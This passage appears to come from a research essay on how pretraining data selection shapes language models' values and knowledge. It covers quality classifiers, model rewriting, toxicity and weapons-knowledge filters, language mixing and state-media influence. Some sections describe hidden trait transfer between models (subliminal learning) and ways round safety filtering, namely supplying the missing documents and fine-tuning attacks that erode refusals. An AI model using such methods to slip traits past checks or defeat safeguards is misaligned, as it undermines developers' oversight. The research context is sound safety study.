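The winning set consists largely of questions and answers, as do many of the tests. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were little help in identifying good training data. Because developers are aiming for a high score, they may have no reason to object if a filter leaves out a well-written essay. Small changes to the good set can also affect the score. With a related selection method, Parmar and colleagues scored 54.7 when they selected text resembling Wikipedia and books, and 54.0 when they added scientific papers to the target.

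The same text can count as high quality for one test and low quality for another. Seto and colleagues treated FineWeb-Edu as their high-quality corpus when they tested models in English, French and German. For a Chinese exam they relabelled it as low quality, because it covers some of the exam's topics poorly. Models trained on a Chinese translation of FineWeb-Edu did worse on the exam than models trained on educational pages originally written in Chinese.

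Unlike the audits, these results concern trained models, but they measure abilities rather than dispositions. Aynetdinov and colleagues say they didn't test their models for bias, and warn that educational text can contain society's prejudices and that repeating it might amplify them. A five-point gain on school science is a good reason to filter, but it doesn't show whether the filter also changed how a model writes about strikes or religion.

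### When models write the text

Models influence the corpus even when people wrote every page in it. FineWeb-Edu depends on Llama 3's ratings, which tend to be generous. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages with the same instructions, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages on which the filter seemed unreliable, so the typical gap is probably smaller. OpenHermes, which supplies half of DataComp-LM's examples of good text, consists of text that models generated. A page written by a person can therefore pass DataComp-LM's filter because it resembles a chatbot's answer.

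A newer step is to put model-written text into the corpus directly. A model may write new documents from scratch or rewrite existing web pages, for example as encyclopaedia articles. Nemotron-CC, a large corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of pages that had already been through a filter. Rewriting lets developers get more use out of low-quality pages, but the language model then learns to predict the rewriting model's words instead of the original author's.

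Suppose people complete "The strike was" with "justified" half the time and "harmful" the other half. A model that rewrites text in an encyclopaedic tone might replace either word with "controversial" in half of all cases. If its rewrites make up 40 percent of the corpus, the best prediction gives "controversial" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other two words 0.4. The training distribution now includes the rewriting model's word choices, even though none of the original writers called the strike controversial.

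Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give examples of such habits. They had Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, and told it to keep every fact, add nothing and change only style and formatting. In a tea review, Qwen changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading about "a Notable Cup of Tea". It removed "lol" from a haiku post and wrote that the author "expresses their enjoyment". Despite the instruction to add nothing, it ended a page on binary code with a sentence recommending the activity as practical and engaging. Across many pages, changes like these would replace first-person writing with a narrator's descriptions of the people who wrote it.

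Quality classifiers tend to score pages higher after a model rewrites them. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two classifiers from NVIDIA showed larger increases. The tea review's score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass a cut-off of two, although the rewrite contained no more information than the original. At a cut-off of three, the classifiers accepted 5 to 7 percent of rewritten pages whose originals had scored two or less. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. A developer who rewrites pages and then filters them will therefore tend to keep those closest to a model's version of Wikipedia's style.

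The same could happen by accident as people publish more model-written text online. This may be one reason for the slight rise in FineWeb's educational quality that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured. The share of tokens that pass FineWeb-Edu's cut-off rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since, but the figures don't establish a cause.

The studies of rewriting described here measured the corpus, so they do not show whether a rewriting model also passes on opinions. The pretraining experiments by Tan and colleagues do show that a new model can pick up what a judge model rewards, but in those experiments the developers wanted the transfer and gave the judge explicit instructions.

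A model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the fine-tuning. A quality classifier couldn't have caught this, because nothing in the sequences refers to owls.

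The effect mostly failed to appear when the two models came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on almost any subject moves its weights towards the other's, and it picks up unrelated traits as well. A new base model starts from random weights, so text from an unrelated model probably can't influence it in this hidden way. The risk is greater when developers continue training an existing model on text from a closely related model. The experiments also used fine-tuning on narrow data, which is very different from pretraining on trillions of varied tokens.

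Visible wording has no such limit, because any model trained on a corpus learns its common phrases. Developers could measure this effect by having two models rewrite the same pages, training a new model on each version, and comparing the new models' opinions after identical fine-tuning.

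## Filters for offensive and dangerous text

Developers use quality classifiers to make a model more capable, so any effect on its values is a by-product. Other filters openly rest on moral judgements, such as that hate speech, pornography or knowledge about weapons should be kept out of the corpus. It is less clear whose text these filters remove, and whether removing it changes the model as developers intend.

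### How filters recognise harm

The simplest filter is a word list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the developers of C4 dropped every page containing any word from a list first written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Because the filter ignores context, it removes advice on sexual health along with pornography. Some lists also contain strange entries. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a published hate speech list to web pages, and its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

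A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on texts that people have labelled. Google's Perspective API, one of the best known, learned from online comments and counts a text as toxic if the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. That rule suits a comment section better than a novel or a court record. Classifiers also learn accidental patterns in their labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) explains that African American English and mentions of minorities often occur with the toxic label in the training data, so a classifier can treat them as signs of toxicity. Classifiers can also miss hostile text that uses polite words.

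More recently, developers have used a language model to rate pages against a written definition of harm, much as FineWeb-Edu's developers did for educational value. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model can take context into account, but its ratings depend on what its developers consider harmful.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) compared three language models trained to check chatbot conversations for safety, using sentences that four older filters had passed. Over two thirds of the "unsafe" verdicts from Meta's Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's own usage policy, concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of those from MD-Judge, which came out of academic research, concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Of those from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 23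 percent concerned politically sensitive content, which few people outside China would consider a safety matter.

Older classifiers also flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the classifier used for Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and another that developers had used on the Pile. The second flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the first had flagged, so developers who choose a filter also choose what counts as harmful.

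### Whose text the early filters removed

The C4 list removed far more than pornography. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31 percent were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Using software that guesses a text's dialect, the paper also estimated that the list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. At those rates, the ratio of African American English documents to White-aligned ones fell by almost 40 percent.

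The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed documents with the words "lesbian" or "gay", most were sexual or offensive. But 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were not, and some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

Those figures describe the corpus. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also trained models with 1.4 billion weights each on C4 and on three versions that they had filtered further with Perspective. They had each model continue thousands of harmless openings, 25 times each. The last column shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

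| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Openings with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| Toxicity score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| Toxicity score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Toxicity score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, but human raters also found less toxicity in what the filtered models wrote. This is clear evidence that a moral filter can change a base model's disposition. Measures against toxicity also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups. Keeping the original model and using a separate classifier to discard its toxic continuations reduced toxicity more than training on any of the filtered corpora, bringing the figure down to 5 percent.

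*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found similar damage when developers reduced toxicity by fine-tuning a model or steering its output. Any method that relies on biased toxicity labels can pass on their bias, so the problem isn't specific to pretraining.

### What later pipelines changed

Developers have since tried other methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and corpora. Falcon's developers used a blocklist of websites, among other rules. The Dolma team used a toxicity classifier and checked how it treated different dialects of English. For Llama 3, Meta detected toxic text but did not remove it at that stage, and used the information in a later step. Many developers say little about their filtering. Google's report on Gemma describes its safety filtering in general terms, and the reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and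 DeepSeek-V3, mention no such filter.

Newer filters remove less text, but they don't always remove it more evenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter would delete from a sample of web pages:

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% |

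Dolma's classifier deleted far fewer mentions than the word list, but the ratio between women and men was larger. Some of this gap probably reflects the subject of the pages, since pornographic actors were the largest group among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. A developer may well want those pages gone, but removing them still lowers women's share of the remaining text.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found that C4's list flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68 and 44 percent. The sample contained only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so these figures are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged, including one about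 a Black woman in the early 1970s who sang about sex. The gap between the students' judgments and the filters' is too large to dismiss, even though there were only two students and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

### Where to set the cut-off

Even an accurate filter with no bias against any group can remove more harmless text than harmful text if harmful pages are rare. Suppose 1 percent of 10 million pages are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. It removes 95,000 harmful pages and 495,000 harmless ones, so about 84 percent of the pages it removes are harmless.

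Developers can move the cut-off, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two show what the same classifier might do with a higher or lower cut-off.

| Cut-off | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages removed | Harmless share of removed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20,000 | 99,000 | 55% |
| Middle | 5,000 | 495,000 | 84% |
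| Strict | 1,000 | 1,485,000 | 94% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle cut-off removes another 15,000 harmful pages, but also 396,000 harmless ones, or about 26 for each harmful page. Moving from the middle to the strict cut-off removes about 248 harmless pages for each additional harmful one. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if keeping a harmful page is between 26 and 248 times as bad as losing a harmless one. A developer can't determine whether that is so from the classifier's accuracy.

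Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

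The judgement can be read off the cut-off itself. If a score p is the true probability that a page is toxic, removing the page is the better choice when

p × (cost of keeping a toxic page) > (1 − p) × (cost of losing a harmless page)

A cut-off of 0.05, the strictest that Welbl and colleagues tried, makes sense if keeping a toxic page is at least 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one. That cut-off removed 78 percent of C4, although only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more. The cut-off of 0.8 in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test implies instead that losing a harmless page is four times as bad as keeping a toxic one. Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities, but it was trained on comments, so they may be less accurate for whole web pages.

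Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A filter has to keep or drop each page, so it can't do this. But developers can keep a doubtful page and label it, as Korbak and colleagues did with their "good" and "bad" markers. This postpones the decision about how to use the page until someone runs the model.

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method and classifying unclear evidence. Her argument also applies to building a filter. Maini and colleagues scored each page with two classifiers and used the score indicating greater risk, to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. Stranisci and colleagues asked their students what harm could come from keeping a sentence and from removing it. Most labelled datasets record whether a text is toxic but not what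 harm could come from removing it.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some recent filters are meant to remove facts rather than offensive language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the midtraining documents.

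A second version sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which approved almost half of them. So the word list alone had removed many documents that a closer check would have kept.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the original and filtered corpora, using 550 billion tokens for each. On questions without answer choices, the filtered models scored no better than random guessing on the dangerous topics, while their scores on other subjects hardly changed. The effect of filtering also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

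When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used the passage as well as the unfiltered models did. An attacker who can find the right documents can therefore get around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics, but found no convincing improvement.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored documents with a small fine-tuned classifier and pretrained models on either filtered or unfiltered text, in equal amounts. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so accuracy above chance fell by a third. At the cut-off they chose, scores on tests of harmless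 abilities did not drop significantly, although results for mathematics varied at other cut-offs.

Anthropic's team chose the cut-off by comparing the loss of dangerous knowledge with the loss of useful knowledge, mainly in chemistry and biology. They say a developer can choose a different balance for a different use. Their best classifier on artificial examples was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real documents, the filter stopped working, and the models did slightly better on the dangerous questions. They suggest harm in this field is too subtle to define in short instructions.

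In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for a released open-weight model.

### Why behaviour is harder to filter out

A model can lack the facts needed to help with a weapon and still be willing to try. Filtering seems to control this willingness much less reliably than it controls what the model knows.

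Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a web corpus. They then trained every model to be an assistant in the same way, including with examples of refusing harmful requests. All the models then refused such requests almost every time. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onward adds something to the row above.

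| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus invented conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think it had not seen enough harmful text to learn how to respond. Training on new text with an explicit moral message, written by a second language model, made it better at refusing. In one example, the second model turned a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The opening of the conversation leaves out the city and the year, so this method can lose historical detail while adding moral guidance.

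In a further version, Maini and colleagues left harmful text in the corpus but scattered a warning tag through it. When the trained model wrote an answer, software discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. About 8 percent of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 30 percent when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from Maini's team and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. But a tendency to insult people or comply with bad requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. Welbl and colleagues made base models less toxic with filters,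 but didn't test them after fine-tuning.

### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 alone and on mixtures of C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share in steps to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from one test, on a scale of 0 to 100.

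| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, as expected from the loss formula, but less toxic after each treatment. Weak steering reduced its toxicity score to less than half of the other model's, and the two predicted ordinary text about equally well. The advantage was largest when 4chan made up around 10 percent of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

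Li and colleagues attribute this to the way networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, suppressing it also disturbs the unrelated concepts that share its direction. More toxic examples should give toxicity a more distinct direction. Simple probes did detect toxicity better inside the model trained on 4chan, but the average improvement was only about one percentage point.

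These models are small, and the experiment doesn't show that developers should stop filtering, because it didn't test an unfiltered crawl. It added 4chan text to C4, which had already been filtered with a word list. A corpus that is 10 percent 4chan contains far more of that forum than an unfiltered crawl would.

This evidence undermines the view that less filtering makes a model more neutral. Adding toxic text made the base model more abusive by default, and so less neutral if neutrality means having no leaning. The same text made the model more neutral, at least about toxicity, if neutrality means that fine-tuning can freely overwrite a model's leanings. Li and colleagues' reason for keeping the text is also moral, because they want the final model to be less toxic. Filtering out dangerous knowledge makes a model resist later changes. O'Brien and colleagues count that as a success because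 they wanted to stop other people from overwriting the developers' choice.

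## The mix of languages

Developers also decide how much of each language goes into the corpus. People who write in different languages live under different governments and disagree about religion, family and politics, so this decision affects which views a model learns to predict. The corpus can also reflect a government's decisions, because in some languages a state-controlled press writes much of the text about politics.

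### How developers set each language's share

Errors by language-detection software do the most damage to rare languages. Suppose a crawl contains 100 million pages in English and 10,000 in a rare language, and the software mislabels one English page in a thousand as the rare language. The rare language's collection then contains 100,000 English pages, ten times the number of pages actually in that language.

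The simplest way to weight the languages is to keep their natural shares, in proportion to the number of words collected in each. This leaves most languages with almost nothing. A common alternative is temperature sampling, which Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, define as follows:

share of language l = n(l)^(1/τ) / Σ n(k)^(1/τ)

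Here n(l) is the number of words collected in language l, and the sum runs over all the languages. The temperature τ is a number that developers choose. A value of 1 gives the natural shares, and higher values bring the shares closer together. For a crawl with 99 billion words in one language and 1 billion in another, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Share of larger language | Share of smaller language | Weight of a word in the smaller language, relative to one in the larger |
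|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 91% | 9% | 10 |
| 3.3 | 80% | 20% | 25 |
| Very high | 50% | 50% | 99 |

Foroutan and colleagues used a temperature of 3.3. At that temperature, in a corpus of 100 billion words, the model in this example would train on the smaller language's text about 20 times, far more than the four to seven repetitions the Olmo 3 team allowed.

Raising the shares of small languages can make a model worse in large ones. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which English always made up 40 percent. When they added 400 other languages in their natural shares, the 25 largest of these took 55 of the remaining 60 billion tokens. When they used temperature sampling, which raises the shares of smaller languages, the same 25 took only 22 billion. The model trained on natural shares scored 49.6 percent on English tests,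 while the one trained with temperature sampling scored 42.1 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to English benefiting from text in related languages, such as German and French, and to the often poor quality of text in the smallest languages.

Deciding how much performance in English to give up for the sake of smaller languages is a value judgement. In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues divided the languages in their corpus into a few dozen "target" languages, in which the model should do well, and 1,789 "tail" languages, which were a secondary goal. The team, which is based in Switzerland, included Romansh and Swiss German among the targets and put Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, in the tail.

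### What the tokenizer adds

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, most common English words become single tokens, and words in rarer languages break into many short pieces. Foroutan and colleagues used an existing tokenizer with about 131,000 tokens for experiments with up to 1,834 languages. They acknowledge that it may have limited performance in the smaller languages, but a vocabulary that served every language well would have needed far more memory.

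The number of tokens a language needs per sentence affects its weight in training. Suppose an average sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in a rarer language. If each language gets a billion tokens, the training data contains 50 million English sentences but only 20 million in the other language, and so fewer facts and opinions in that language. If developers instead include equal numbers of sentences, the rarer language contributes two and a half times as many tokens to the loss. Developers can't give the two languages equal numbers of both tokens and sentences, just as they can't weight both tokens and documents equally.

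The tokenizer also affects how much training on one language changes a model's answers in another. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, and therefore many tokens, while Chinese and English share few. What a model learns from Chinese text should then affect its answers in Japanese more than its answers in English.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

In May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues published six connected studies in *Nature* under the title *State media control influences large language models*. They started with two collections of news that the Chinese state scripts or curates, which they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

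The researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences overlapped. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off for whether one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. One assistant judged that this was true of 86 percent of the pairs, and the other judged that it was true of 95 percent.

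About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The matches were concentrated in political text. Documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate, but 3 to 24 percent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword. A model predicting what follows a Chinese leader's name relies mostly on documents that mention that leader, so these higher rates matter more for political questions than the overall figure.

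This text is hard to filter out. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the corpus. CulturaX's developers had already deduplicated the corpus, but most matching pages repeat passages rather than whole articles, which methods that compare whole documents can easily miss. State media also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers.

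Even a perfect filter would not make the corpus neutral. Developers would have to decide which governments' news to remove, which is a political judgement. They also couldn't restore the criticism that censors had kept off the web.

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of these models had memorised the scripted text. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen such text in training, but the test can't show whether it affected their answers.

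### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
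- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without any that matched state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions. They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the original model, which had received only the fine-tuning, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government.

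After 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was the more favourable one almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" show how far the models could diverge:

| Additional text (64,000 documents) | Answer, in short |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
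| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Of the six studies, only this one changes the training text, so only this one shows directly that the text causes the lean. The comparison sets matter because any Chinese text might make a model more favourable to China if people who write in Chinese tend to think better of the country. The ordinary web pages did have some of this effect. But scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects from the same period, so neither language nor topic can explain all of the scripted articles' effect.

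The shift also appeared in other languages, roughly in line with how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. After training on scripted news, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, and answers in English changed too.

The experiment differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The scripted articles came at the end of training, and networks tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. In a commercial corpus, such articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers also updated the model through a small set of added weights to save computation. They later repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model, but say they can't know how closely any such test resembles commercial training. They did show that a model's political answers can change when only the training text changes,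 and that ordinary English fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the difference.

### From one model to commercial chatbots

If commercial models learn from state-coordinated media in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which had been written in Chinese. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75 percent of the time for questions about China, compared with 53 percent, close to chance, for questions on other subjects.

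When language models judged the answers, the gap was larger for each company's more capable model. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 69 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus, and in 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. In several models, Chinese prompts also led to more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The gap for China persisted when the researchers used questions that real people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

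These audits show that the language of the question changes the answers, but not which part of the training is responsible. The cause could be state-coordinated media, the sincere opinions of Chinese writers, or post-training that works less well in Chinese. A Chinese developer's direct control over its model would probably look different. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the prompts, and it did so in English as well as Chinese.

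The last study looks for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their main language. They asked four commercial models, in English and in the local language, about each country's government, leaders and institutions, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the models gave relatively more favourable answers in the local language. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

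The researchers say that this result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ in wealth, religion and the amount of text they put online, and any of these could contribute. The choice of English for comparison is a less likely explanation, because the pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish instead. It also isn't simply that some languages produce friendlier answers about every government, because the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages.

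Waight and colleagues have repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the cross-country study with newer models, and published the results on a companion website. The newer models complete state-media phrases far more often than the older ones did. All of them still give more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language is −0.89. The pattern is therefore not limited to early chatbots, though its cause is as hard to identify from these results as from the original ones.

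Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced these models mostly without intending to. Developers need not have intended it either, because a corpus that keeps whatever the web contains will favour institutions that publish a lot, repeat their phrasing and charge nothing. The researchers worry that governments will now influence models deliberately.

### Whose values a model expresses in each language

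A model trained mostly on English might express American values in every language, or it might express the values of each language's speakers. Danish and Dutch are useful for testing this because most speakers of each live in one country.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine interviewing, for example, ten random people about a topic such as abortion, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts didn't name a country. A language model then labelled each imaginary answer as for or against. The researchers compared the share in favour with the results of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which representative samples of people in 92 countries answered the same questions.

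A model counts as US-centred in a language if its answers match American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak that language. By this measure, five of the six models were US-centred in Dutch and three in Danish, but none in Portuguese. All six were US-centred in English when compared with English-speaking countries as a whole. In Dutch, the larger Gemma models were less US-centred than the smallest one, but being better at a language didn't reliably bring a model closer to the values of the people who speak it.

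By contrast, Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, tested four models in other languages and concluded that they do not impose English moral norms on every language. The models answered a questionnaire of 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, equality, loyalty and respect for authority, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Scores varied with both the language and the model. GPT-3.5, for instance, averaged 4.7 out of 5 on care in the four languages that Aksoy classes as Western, which include Russian, and 4.1 in the other four.

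The variation shows that the models don't have one fixed set of moral answers. But when Aksoy compared English with each of the other languages, most of the differences were small and not statistically significant, with Spanish as the main exception. Small differences are also what one would expect if English norms influenced the answers in other languages. A better test is whether the answers in each language resemble those of its speakers. Aksoy had human data for six languages, and no model matched people closely in all six. The match was most stable in English, while Arabic and Japanese showed larger gaps. But a large gap in Japanese doesn't show that a model is following American values, because its answers could differ from those of Japanese speakers in some other way.

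The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. They have only English and GPT-3.5 in common. Rystrøm and colleagues measured whether answers were closer to American or local opinion, and Aksoy measured whether scores changed with the language. A model's answers can change from one language to another and still be closer to American than to local opinion in most languages.

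Neither study separates the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's values come from its pretraining text, and American values if they come from mostly English post-training. But the English text in pretraining could also lead a model to express American values when prompted in Danish. All the models they tested had been through both stages.

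### Why these measurements are unstable

A group's answers to a values survey are fairly stable. When Rystrøm and colleagues drew repeated samples from a country's human survey data, the results correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' results correlated less well across different wordings of the prompt, especially in languages other than English.

Such noise limits how well a model can appear to match any population. The standard formula for measurement error is:

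observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between repeated measurements of the model, and r₂ is the same for the population. If r₁ is 0.25 and r₂ is 0.81, the observed correlation would be only 0.45 even if the model's underlying opinions matched the population's perfectly. Rystrøm and colleagues' best matches were around 0.4, so a low score may reflect inconsistency more than foreign values. A new model can also seem more Danish than an older one only because it answers more consistently. In their analysis, consistency predicted the match with human values better than ability in the language did.

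The populations are also similar to one another. Most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a noisy measurement can easily fail to show which of two countries a model resembles more.

Aksoy gave each model the questionnaire 100 times in every language. This averages out the randomness in how a model picks its words, but not the effect of the questionnaire's wording, which stayed the same each time. Aksoy also instructed the models to choose from five fixed options, give no reasons and avoid words such as "cannot" and "however". A model that would normally explain both sides of a question had to pick a rating instead. Even a very precise average may therefore reflect how a model responds to this questionnaire rather than how it normally answers users.

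### Culture in ordinary advice

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked models for advice instead of giving them questionnaires. They wrote 20 questions about subjects such as health, business and education, based on what people ask chatbots, and left out any reference to a country or culture. Five models answered each question ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated all the answers into English and had another language model classify each one by which of six cultures it reflected. Using only the translations, it assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language.

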